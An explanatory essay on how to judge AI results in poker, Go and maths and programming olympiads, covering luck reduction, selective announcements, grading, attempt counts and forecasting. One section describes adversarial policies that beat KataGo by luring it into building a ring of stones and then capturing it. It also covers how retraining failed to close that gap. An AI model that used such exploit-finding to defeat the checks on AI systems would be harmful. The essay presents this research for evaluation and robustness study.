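The organisers tried to reduce the effect of luck by dealing the same cards twice. Polk and Les formed one pair, and Kim and Li the other. When one member of a pair played a hand against Claudico, the partner played the same deal in another room with the cards reversed. Suppose one human holds aces against Claudico's kings and wins 5,000 chips, while the partner holds kings against Claudico's aces and loses 10,000. Claudico played the deal better overall by 5,000 chips, even though it lost the first hand.

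The luck of the deal cancels only within a pair, so the pair totals are more meaningful than the individual ones. Polk and Les together won 133,189 chips, and Kim and Li won 599,524. Les may have lost to Claudico partly because he had worse cards than Polk.

Duplicate deals still leave a lot of luck. Good poker players randomise their decisions so that opponents can't predict them, so a bluff may come at a good or bad moment by chance. The two copies of a deal can also play out differently after the first bet, leading to a huge pot in one room and an early fold in the other.

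A later Carnegie Mellon program, Libratus, played four specialists over 20 days in January 2017. The match had 120,000 hands, 50% more than in 2015. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the final lead as 1,766,250 chips, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 4 for that rate and a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 22.

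The extra hands were enough to explain the improved precision. If the humans had kept up their 2015 margin for 120,000 hands, their win would also have been statistically significant. Libratus's win was more convincing mainly because its margin was larger.

Brown and Sandholm state that their p-value is valid only if the hands are independent and each possible result has the same probability in every hand. The match did not strictly meet these conditions, because both sides adapted as it went on. The professionals studied Libratus together between sessions. After each day's play, Libratus identified the bet sizes that the humans had used to probe its strategy, and a supercomputer worked out better responses overnight to the three most important gaps. Libratus led by nearly four standard errors, so modest dependence between hands would not overturn the result, but the true p-value is probably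 larger than 0.0002.

### Subtracting luck with AIVAT

Burch and colleagues needed far fewer hands from each opponent when they evaluated the program DeepStack against professionals in late 2016. They used AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool), which estimates how much luck affected each hand and subtracts it.

Suppose that, before the next card, DeepStack's position is worth an average of 2 chips over all the cards that could come. The actual card raises the estimated value to 10. AIVAT subtracts the difference of 8 as luck, so if DeepStack eventually wins 12 chips, the adjusted result is 4. If a bad card had lowered the value, AIVAT would have added the difference instead.

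AIVAT makes the same correction for DeepStack's own random choices, because the researchers know the probability DeepStack gave to each action. It also averages over the other private cards DeepStack could have held, since the human opponent couldn't see them and would have made the same decisions. AIVAT can't correct for luck in the human's choices, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

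The corrections average zero over many hands, even if the estimates of each position's value are poor. Poor estimates leave more noise in the result but do not favour either side. Good estimates can remove most of the noise, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes AIVAT's greater success with DeepStack to the quality of that program's estimates.

DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. By chip count, it won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% margin of error of 22.0. AIVAT gave almost the same win rate, 48.6, with a margin of only 4.0. Reaching that margin by chip count would have required about 30 times as many hands. Burch and colleagues estimated that AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of 44, based on an 85% reduction in the standard deviation.

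AIVAT changed some individual results greatly. Dmitry Lesnoy finished slightly ahead of DeepStack in chips, but the adjusted result put DeepStack ahead by 41.1 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 13.8. After the adjustment, DeepStack was ahead of all 11 players who completed their 3,000 hands, and 10 of those leads were statistically significant.

The clearest demonstration came from 28 short tournaments, each played until one player ran out of chips. DeepStack won 14 and lost 14. Based on wins alone, it had an estimated 50% chance of winning a tournament, give or take about 20 percentage points. Using AIVAT, the estimate was 59%, give or take 1.8 points. That is equivalent to a lead of about 63 Elo points, which is close to the estimate for Deep Blue over Kasparov but has an interval of only 50 to 76.

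*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists later uses of AIVAT, including an experiment in which the poker program Pluribus played against five humans at once. AIVAT can't correct for luck in an olympiad, because it requires known probabilities for chance events, and nobody knows the probability that a jury will choose one problem rather than another.

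The value of a match result also depends on how strong the opponents were. Brown and Sandholm object that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in two-player no-limit poker and that its developers never showed it beating the best earlier programs. Libratus faced specialists and also beat the previous leading program. Its win was therefore better evidence of how a program performs against the best players, even though DeepStack's margin was more precise.

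### Weaknesses that strong opponents did not find

Lee Sedol retired in 2019, describing AI as "an entity that cannot be defeated". In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in 97.3% of 1,000 games. KataGo was searching 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human in ordinary play. The attacking program, called an adversary, was otherwise weak enough to lose to amateurs.

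The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and detects the danger too late, often just one move before the capture. Searching more positions helps KataGo, but the adversary still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

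One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without computer assistance to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert could win even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given that advantage would almost certainly beat any opponent.

A single Elo scale can't represent these results. A 97.3% win rate would put the adversary more than 600 points above KataGo, which is far above human professionals, who are far above the amateurs who beat the adversary. The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo works well when players who are good against one opponent tend to be good against others, which isn't the case for an adversary trained against a single opponent.

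KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network.

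| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
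| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different adversaries, so they do not form a single trend. The defences made attacks harder, but none protected against every newly trained attack. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. Another adversary still won 42% when KataGo searched 65,536.

Matches against professionals had not revealed this problem. ELF OpenGo, another program, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, which puts it at least 280 Elo points ahead of them by the exact method. People have since beaten it with the ring strategy. KataGo had been available since 2019, and many players, including professionals, used it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

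Professionals play the moves that usually work against strong opponents, and those moves rarely lead to the positions where the programs fail. They also get few attempts. Lee had five games against AlphaGo, and the vision transformer program played three against professionals, winning two. The adversary, by contrast, trained against fixed copies of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. A match can show that a machine beats strong players who play normally, but not how it would do against an opponent with time to search for its mistakes.

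## What lies behind an announced result?

Lee Sedol's match with AlphaGo was scheduled in advance and broadcast live, so the public would have known if AlphaGo had lost. DeepMind held the earlier match against Fan Hui in private and announced the 5–0 score three months later. Olympiad results are often more like the Fan Hui match, because the public learns a score only if the developer decides to publish it.

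Suppose ten laboratories attempt an olympiad and each has a 20% chance of winning gold. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If only the winners publish, readers will very likely hear that AI has won gold, even though each laboratory had an 80% chance of failing.

Unreported failures can reverse what an announced result suggests about the field. In July 2025, two laboratories announced gold. If no others entered, that outcome is about six times as probable if each laboratory had a 50% chance of gold as if each had a 20% chance. If eight others entered and failed, two golds out of ten is about seven times as probable at 20%. With four unreported failures, the outcome is about equally probable at either chance.

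Real laboratories' results aren't independent, since the laboratories face the same problems and use similar methods. If they all succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one gold would be only 20%. The same arithmetic applies when a single company tries ten versions of its system and announces the best result.

### Who stayed silent?

In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI worried that Google might publish a result for AlphaProof, its 2024 silver-medal system, only if the result was good. In *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a record of discussions among users of the proof language Lean, a contributor guessed that OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI were building systems for that year's IMO, and doubted that they would announce low scores.

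OpenAI announced a gold-level score. Google announced one for Gemini but gave no score for AlphaProof. Scientific American also described results from the start-up Harmonic and from ByteDance, but none from unreleased DeepSeek or xAI systems. A company that never entered would also have announced no result, so these gaps don't show that anyone hid a failure.

Some developers publish weaker results. ByteDance reported a silver-level score in the year of the first golds, and NVIDIA published its score of 30 in 2026 after two companies had announced perfect scores of 42. But the AFP report in The Standard on those perfect scores described the two companies only as the first to announce and did not say how many had entered. The IMO publishes every student contestant's marks, including the zeros, so there is no such uncertainty about the students' results.

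### Official and private grading

Google and OpenAI got the same score in 2025, but different people graded their solutions. IMO coordinators, who mark the students' papers, graded Google's. OpenAI recruited three former IMO medallists, who marked each proof independently and then agreed on a score.

The companies also disagreed about when they were allowed to announce. According to *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, the organisers had asked the firms they were working with to publish on 28 July. OpenAI published on 19 July. Google published on 21 July, with permission, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said it had waited out of respect for the IMO board's original request. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that a board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did.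 Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI was outside the official arrangement.

Hassabis described Google's results as "officially graded and certified". *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by a participant, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few coordinators is different from going through the full process. vEnhance explains that the organisers settle a marking scheme for each problem before the exam, covering the usual kinds of partial progress, and that national leaders see their own students' solutions. Coordinators then compare cases so that similar work earns similar marks. One coordinator complained that company representatives had walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot.

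The full grading process matters most for incomplete or unusual proofs, where graders must decide how many points to deduct for a gap. A clean and complete proof is much easier to mark, and both companies published theirs for anyone to check. But both scores were exactly on the gold boundary. A contributor to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* accepted that OpenAI's system performed roughly as claimed, but thought fairer judges might have deducted enough to put it just below gold. If a stricter marker had a 5% chance of taking a point off each of the five proofs, the chance of getting silver would be 23%, with no difference in the system's ability.

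Mathematicians can avoid most of this uncertainty by having a computer check the proof. Harmonic, for example, posted machine-checkable proofs of five of the 2025 problems. Someone still has to translate the problem correctly into the software's language, and the mathematician Emily Riehl notes in Scientific American that the systems using this approach needed days.

### Conditions that change a score

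Correct marking shows that the submitted proofs are sound, but not how the entrant produced them. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the methods, including how much computing power the companies used and whether people had helped.

Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, noted on Mastodon that what AI can do depends on how people test it. He imagined a team leader who never solves a problem for the students but changes the conditions of the exam. The leader might give them several days per problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or allow computers, textbooks and internet searches. The leader might also let the students work together and steer them away from dead ends, then submit only the best of their six solutions or, if none was good enough, withdraw without revealing that the team had taken part. Tao warned that students who would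 miss a bronze medal under normal conditions might reach gold under some of these.

Several real entries resemble Tao's examples. In 2024, people translated the problems into formal language for Google's systems, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, Google's system worked from the original wording within the students' time limit. But it explored several solutions in parallel, and Luong and Lockhart disclosed that Google had given it a collection of high-quality solutions to other problems and general hints for IMO questions. OpenAI reported using no tools or IMO-specific training, but did not reveal how much computing power it used.

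Two scores of 35 may therefore measure different things, and neither is directly comparable with a student's 35, though this does not make the results invalid. The *IMO 2025* post called for an arbiter outside the companies to set and publish the conditions. IOI's *IC 2025 Jul minutes* (2025) show similar concern at the informatics olympiad. After colleagues in sponsorship talks had invited AI companies to compete on site, a committee member cited the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a cautionary tale.

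### How many attempts, and who chose the best?

A system that uses best-of-n selection produces n solutions and submits the one it judges best. If each solution has a 20% chance of being correct, and the attempts are independent, at least one of 32 will be correct 99.9% of the time. But the system benefits fully only if it can recognise a correct solution, and if it picks at random, its chance of submitting one stays at 20%.

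Riehl compared the method to several students working separately and then submitting their best solution, which would probably raise human scores too. This is a good objection to ranking the system against individual students, but a weaker one to crediting it with the proof, because choosing correctly without a marker's help is part of the skill being tested.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* gives an unusually full account of the effort behind its result. For each 2026 problem, NVIDIA's system wrote 384 proofs in the first round. Two versions of the model then each checked every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 checks were favourable. If it accepted none, it revised the most promising proofs, producing up to 192 new attempts per round. The six problems took 2.3 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and about 4,800 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour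 is one AI chip running for an hour).

Extra attempts from the same model helped less than the formula for independent attempts suggests. On 30 trial problems, doubling the attempts from 128 to 256 raised the number of problems with an accepted proof from 13 to 14. The judges' total score for the best proofs rose from 135 to 139 out of 210. Adding 64 attempts from a differently trained version instead helped more, raising the score to 159 with about the same number of tokens.

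Choosing between proofs was also imperfect. NVIDIA's internal checks put its contest score at about 32, and a panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic later gave almost the same figure. The official graders awarded 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each and both sets of AI judges gave more. Agreement between AI judges is therefore only limited evidence that a proof is correct on the hardest problems.

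Programming contests allow another kind of retry, in which the contest's own judge reports whether a program works. OpenAI's system used this at the 2025 ICPC finals, where it needed nine submissions for what the company called the hardest problem. OpenAI's statement, as VentureBeat quotes it, doesn't identify that problem, though reports can leave the impression that it was Problem C, which no university team solved.

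Feedback is more useful at the IOI, where the judge reports partial scores. Ficek and colleagues tested a general version of NVIDIA's programming model on the 2025 problems. It averaged 304 points out of 600 with one attempt per problem and 502 when it made all 50 permitted submissions and used the scores as feedback. The gold cutoff was 438.3, so its average exceeded gold only with repeated submissions. Students may also submit 50 times, but they can't write hundreds of candidate programs between submissions.

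### The official 2026 procedure and two unofficial runs

The IMO had a more controlled procedure for AI systems in 2026. According to The Standard, companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and had to submit solutions within a time limit. RedNote said that the rules banned all human intervention during testing and that the organisers graded the solutions. NVIDIA received the organisers' problem files and worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did.

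This procedure removed the main doubts about grading and timing, but neither account mentions a limit on computing power or an inspection of the companies' machines. Releasing a model helps outsiders check what it can do. NVIDIA published its specially trained models, code and submitted proofs. The South China Morning Post's Chen reported that RedNote promised to release its model "in the near future", without giving a date.

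By contrast, Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four AI systems and wrote on LinkedIn that all of them scored 42, The Standard reported. The report doesn't include how many attempts each system made, what instructions it received or who marked the proofs. Without those details, the claim adds little to the official results.

The software company behind the coding assistant Cline disclosed much more about its own run, including the models' full working. Those details show that the evidence for its headline, *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, is weak. The company ran each model several times, kept the model's best mark on each problem, and fixed faults in its own software partway through. The quoted price covers only each model's best run, not the other attempts.

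Keeping the best mark after grading differs from best-of-n selection because the grader's marks determine which attempt counts. Suppose a system solves each of six problems half the time. With one attempt at each, it solves three on average and has a 1.6% chance of solving all six. If someone marks four attempts at each problem and keeps the best, the average rises to 5.6 and the chance of solving all six rises to 68%. Anthropic avoided this when testing Opus 5 by choosing in advance which solutions the human experts would mark.

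Cline's graders were AI models too. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash 30 points, one above the gold boundary, with full marks on three problems and nine points for partial progress on the others. NVIDIA's official score of 30 included four complete proofs. *AutoFyn Technical Report* describes a stricter standard for its own tests on the same exam: 7 points for a complete proof and 0 for one with an essential gap. By that standard, the DeepSeek model would have scored 21, below the silver boundary.

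The two unofficial runs also disagree. Das reported 42 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while Cline reported 35 even after keeping the best attempts. Different settings, different graders or ordinary variation between runs could explain the gap. Some of the models may well deserve their scores, but the runs are too loosely controlled to confirm it, especially when a medal depends on one or two points.

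### Problems the developer has already seen

New contest problems largely prevent contamination, in which a model reproduces an answer from its training data, but only if the model finished training before the problems came out. A model with internet access could still look up a solution. Cline told its models not to use the internet, gave them only a tool for submitting answers, and checked the records of each run for signs of browsing.

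A developer can also adapt the software to problems that the model has never seen. For example, after the 2025 IMO, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles built a scaffold with which Gemini 2.5 Pro reportedly solved the same five problems as the gold-level systems. Burnham noted in Epoch AI's review of the contest that nobody had registered the test in advance or independently verified it. The team's early prompts gave two hints, to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. Even without hints, a developer who tries ten scaffolds, each with a 20% chance of working, has the same 89% chance of at least one success as the ten laboratories described at the start.

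Such an experiment can still show that the model has the necessary mathematical knowledge. To show that the scaffold can solve unfamiliar problems, the developer has to finalize its design and then run it on a new exam.

Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA used the 2025 IOI problems to choose their training data and design their system. They then ran it during the 2026 contest, under the students' time and submission limits and without internet access. The new problems were not yet public, so they could not have been in the training data, and the developers could not have adapted the system to known solutions.

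The developers built the system for this contest and trained its model on programming solutions written by another model, GLM 5.2. They stored the model's internal numbers less precisely, which cut its average score on a single attempt at the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but made it 3.7 times as fast. They accepted the lower score because the extra speed let them generate more candidate programs. For each problem, the system could write up to 200 programs in each of four rounds and 1,000 in the fifth. It ran the last batch on test inputs it had generated and used the results to choose its final ten submissions. At its peak, the run used 760 GPUs.

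The score of 535.4 points is strong evidence that this system could solve that year's problems under those limits. It is weaker evidence of what the underlying model can do in ordinary use. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the system and the students did not have equal resources. The IOI did not supervise the run, so readers have to trust NVIDIA's account of the conditions.

### Does the computing effort matter?

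When an AI system solves a problem that none could solve before, that matters more than how much computing power or time it used, because developers can often make a method more efficient once they know it works. For example, Google's systems needed days for some problems in 2024, and a year later a new one solved five within the students' time limit.

The reply works best for claims about what is possible. If an AI system produces a correct proof and nobody supplied the key idea, that shows the system can produce it, however many drafts it discarded. This remains true even if nine other laboratories failed and didn't announce it.

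Claims that a system is reliable, or better than people, need more evidence than an announced result. A reader who wants to use the system must know how often it succeeds within a practical number of attempts, and a comparison with students depends on the resources each had. Extra time can also change the score. When NVIDIA let its IMO system continue past the deadline, the system produced a better attempt at Problem 6 after almost eight and a half hours. Independent mathematicians who had not seen the official marking scheme gave this attempt 4 points, which would have raised the total from 30 to 33.

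### What an announcement must state

For readers to interpret a result, the developer needs to say how many systems it entered and whether it had committed to publishing every score. It should identify the exact model and scaffold, describe any special training, hints, tools or human help, and say when it fixed the design and when it first had access to the problems. The announcement should give the number of attempts, how the system or its developer chose among them, and the time and computing power used. It should also say who marked the work and by what standard, and include the submitted solutions.

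The table shows some of these facts for five of the runs.

| Run | Marked by | Attempts per problem | Computing effort | Special preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, IMO 2025 | Former medallists it recruited | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None for the IMO, according to OpenAI |
| Google, IMO 2025 | IMO coordinators | Several in parallel, number not disclosed | Not disclosed | Extra training, example solutions and general hints |
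| NVIDIA, IMO 2026 | Official IMO graders | 384, then up to 192 per round | About 4,800 GPU-hours | Two specially trained versions of the model |
| NVIDIA, IOI 2026 | Contest submission platform | Up to 1,800 programs, with at most 50 submitted | Up to 760 GPUs at once | Training and scaffold adapted to the contest |
| Cline's DeepSeek run, IMO 2026 | Other AI models | Several, keeping the best mark | 12 cents for the best run only | Software faults fixed partway through |

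Contest organisers can require some of this disclosure. In 2026, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), another contest for school students, published rules for a separate AI track. Its *Rules & Format* sets out how the organisers evaluate and rank the systems and publish the results. The detailed rules (IOAI, 2026) require the model itself to submit its answers and allow only representatives registered in advance to submit official results. Each model must also write a short technical report on every problem within 30 minutes of the end of the day's contest, and the organisers later publish all the reports.

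A developer can disclose its attempts and computing power months after announcing a result, as NVIDIA did. But outsiders can't work out afterwards who withdrew quietly, so organisers need to publish the list of entrants before anyone knows the scores.

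## What did forecasters predict, and how far should the result have moved them?

After an event, people tend to remember having expected it. A few days before the July 2025 exam, traders in Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance at 45%. After OpenAI and Google announced their gold-level scores that month, some commenters called the result obvious.

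When forecasters record in advance the odds, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether the event happened, nobody can adjust them later to suit the result. If forecasters also write down what they would conclude from each outcome, they can't decide afterwards that a surprising result meant nothing.

### How far a result should move a belief

Bayes' rule turns a likelihood ratio into a change of belief. In its odds form, the rule is:

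posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds in favour of a hypothesis before the result, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. A probability of 25%, for example, means odds of 1 to 3.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was unusually explicit about how far a contest result would move his forecast. He saw a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025 would raise that to perhaps 40%. This would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating a gold medal as twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it was not.

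Christiano put the chance of a gold medal at 8% and the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25%, rising to 40% if an AI won gold. Together, these figures imply a 12.8% chance of gold if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and a 6.4% chance otherwise. They also imply that a failure to win gold, which Christiano expected, should have lowered the 25% to 23.7%. That is a change of about one percentage point, compared with 15 points if an AI had won gold.

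A result that is equally probable under every hypothesis has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change anyone's beliefs about which hypothesis is true. When the hypotheses do differ, the result's prior probability limits how much it can raise any belief. Someone who gave an event a 90% chance can raise a belief by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, when it happens. If they gave it an 8% chance, the limit is 12.5.

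The same result can also move people by different amounts, depending on what they believed before. Ahead of the 2016 Go match, Lee Sedol predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. A player with an 80% chance of winning each game would get one of those scores 74% of the time. If Lee had been that much stronger, AlphaGo would have had only a 0.64% chance of winning 4–1, as it did. If AlphaGo had been that much stronger, the chance would have been 41%, or 64 times as high. Someone who began 95% sure that Lee was the stronger player by that margin, and 5% sure that AlphaGo was, should have finished the match 77% sure that AlphaGo was. The match was strong evidence against Lee's forecast but only weak evidence that AlphaGo was the better player.

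### The Christiano–Yudkowsky forecasts

In November 2021, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, debated whether AI progress would be gradual or sudden. They looked for near-term events they disagreed about and settled on the IMO. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised to see shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. Christiano initially put the chance of a gold medal at about 1% in 2024 and less than 4% by the end of 2025.

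Christiano then checked recent olympiads and found that four complete solutions were enough for gold more often than he had expected. He therefore raised his estimate for gold to 8%, although no AI system had improved in the meantime. He kept the 4% estimate for a different event, an AI solving the hardest problem.

| Proposition, for the IMOs of 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
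| An AI built before the contest can win gold within the time limits | 8% | 16% | Happened in 2025 |
| An AI built before the contest can solve the hardest problem, under the same conditions | 4% | No odds given | No announced system did so |

Yudkowsky originally gave a probability of "at least 16%" for the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. The challenge required developers to release the AI openly before the contest, but Yudkowsky dropped that condition because a company might have the capability and keep it private. After emailing Yudkowsky about the post, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

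Christiano defined the "hardest problem" by a rule, so that nobody could choose it after seeing the results. It was Problem 6 unless Problem 6 was geometry, or Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, it was Problem 3. He believed combinatorics would be the hardest subject for machines, because its problems often need an original idea.

The rule mattered in 2024 because AlphaProof solved Problem 6 but not Problem 3. Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule selected Problem 3. In 2025 the rule selected Problem 6, a tiling problem that neither gold-level system solved. Both times, the rule avoided a problem that AI could solve by routine methods.

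Christiano also stated in advance how far each result should count:

- A win would raise the chance of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump to powerful AI, from about 30% to 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3.
- It would suggest that Christiano's error bars about the future were too narrow.
- Gold in only some of the years, without the hardest problems, would justify a smaller update in the same direction.
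- Bronze or silver, which Christiano thought had a chance of perhaps 20%, would justify no update.

Yudkowsky made no comparable list. During the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky accepted that steady trends pointing away from an early gold would count against the forecast, though less than they would for Christiano.

The 2025 result matched the third item on Christiano's list, gold in one year with the hardest problem unsolved. Christiano confirmed that the gold forecast had come true, and Manifold settled its market as "yes". According to Christiano's advance statement, this result should have raised the chance of transformative AI by 2040 by less than the full 15 points. For example, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 2 would raise it from 25% to 33%.

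In a comment on Manifold before the 2025 contest, Christiano gave some reasons for setting the odds too low. Christiano had competed at the IMO, and people tend to overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are for a machine. Wanting to stay consistent with a more extreme first estimate had also kept the final figure down. But Christiano thought the main reason was that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what had seemed likely in 2021.

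### What the 2022 tournament found

Christiano was not unusually pessimistic. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching IMO gold by 2025, and domain experts 8.6%.

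They had also underestimated AI on three benchmarks.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the full set would be 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under those in the other column, which is the product of the four ratios between the columns. But the same advances in language models drove all four outcomes, so they were not independent, and the evidence in the experts' favour is weaker than that.

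Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts had also been more optimistic about green technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. The experts may have understood AI better, or expected faster progress from technology in general.

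The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and people's views on long-term existential risks. An accurate forecast about the olympiad is therefore little help in deciding whose views on those risks to believe.

Even people who later built the systems had expected less. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI's Alexander Wei predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. In July 2025, Wei announced that OpenAI had achieved a gold-level score on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a much harder exam.

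### Scoring forecasts

Two common rules score a forecast by how much probability the forecaster gave to what happened, with lower scores being better. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the Brier penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The log penalty, measured in bits, is −log₂ p if it happens and −log₂(1 − p) if it doesn't.

Under both the Brier and log rules, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but announces p, the expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. The log rule penalizes overconfidence more severely, with an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that happens.

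The table grades the forecasts for gold by 2025, along with the penalties they would have earned if no AI had won gold.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Log penalty | Brier penalty | Log penalty if no gold | Brier penalty if no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 5.44 | 0.955 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Christiano, 2022 | 8% | 3.64 | 0.846 | 0.12 | 0.006 |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 3.54 | 0.835 | 0.13 | 0.007 |
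| Yudkowsky, 2022 | 16% | 2.64 | 0.706 | 0.25 | 0.026 |
| Manifold traders, July 2025 | 45% | 1.15 | 0.303 | 0.86 | 0.203 |

With one event, the ranking depends only on who gave the highest probability. If no AI had won gold, both scoring rules would have reversed the order. The Manifold traders also had three more years of evidence than the others, so their better score doesn't show better judgement.

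Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%, so his log penalty is one bit lower. Christiano had described this in advance as "1 bit of epistemic credit". Someone who had trusted the two equally could treat their forecasts as rival hypotheses and use Bayes' rule to give Yudkowsky twice the weight now. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, or a factor of 1.1.

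A commenter objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too strong when neither forecaster had studied the question for long, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the doubling suggestion to a footnote. The bet compared a few hours' thought by each person, so it was a poor test of their broader views about AI. Christiano had also written that the bet mainly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that a larger set of bets would have been better.

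It would take many more questions to tell which forecaster was better. Even if 16% was the right figure, an AI would fail to win gold 84% of the time, and Christiano would then get the better score. Suppose the two faced many independent questions, with Christiano always giving 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. If Yudkowsky's figures were right, it would take about 87 questions on average to build up odds of 20 to 1 in his favour. If Christiano's were right, it would take about 106 to build up the same odds in Christiano's favour.

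### Market prices and small print

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so the price can be read as an estimate of the event's probability. Manifold based its market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky forecasts, and the price both rose and fell by large amounts.

| Date | Manifold's price for gold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 58%, until one trader bet it down to 40% |
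| Early 2025 | 81% to 85% |
| About June 2025 | 58% |
| About 12 July 2025 | 45% |
| After OpenAI's announcement | 93% |

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes the result as unexpected because market traders had thought gold unlikely. Their 45% estimate was close to even odds, though, and the same market had put gold as very likely a few months earlier. For a forecaster who went from 8% in 2022 to 45% by July 2025, earlier evidence, including AlphaProof's silver-level score and the new reasoning models, had already removed about 2.5 of the original 3.6 bits of surprise. Readers who followed AI closely therefore had less reason to change their minds in July 2025 than those who hadn't thought about the question since 2022.

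The market price partly reflected uncertainty about the rules. Early in 2025, Manifold traders argued over whether a new model's result on the 2024 exam could settle the question. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest would count.

In his full rules, Christiano anticipated many of the problems with announced results. The AI had four and a half hours for each day's problems and had to submit one final proof per problem. A company could not adjust its system after seeing the problems, or try a hundred systems and report the one that won. But a hundred companies could each try, and one success would be enough for a "yes". The forecast was about the best result in the field, so unannounced failures could not make a "yes" wrong.

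Christiano would also accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, so OpenAI's result could count. But the rules gave no partial credit, so NVIDIA's official gold in 2026 would not have counted, because its four complete solutions were worth 28 points and the gold boundary was 29.

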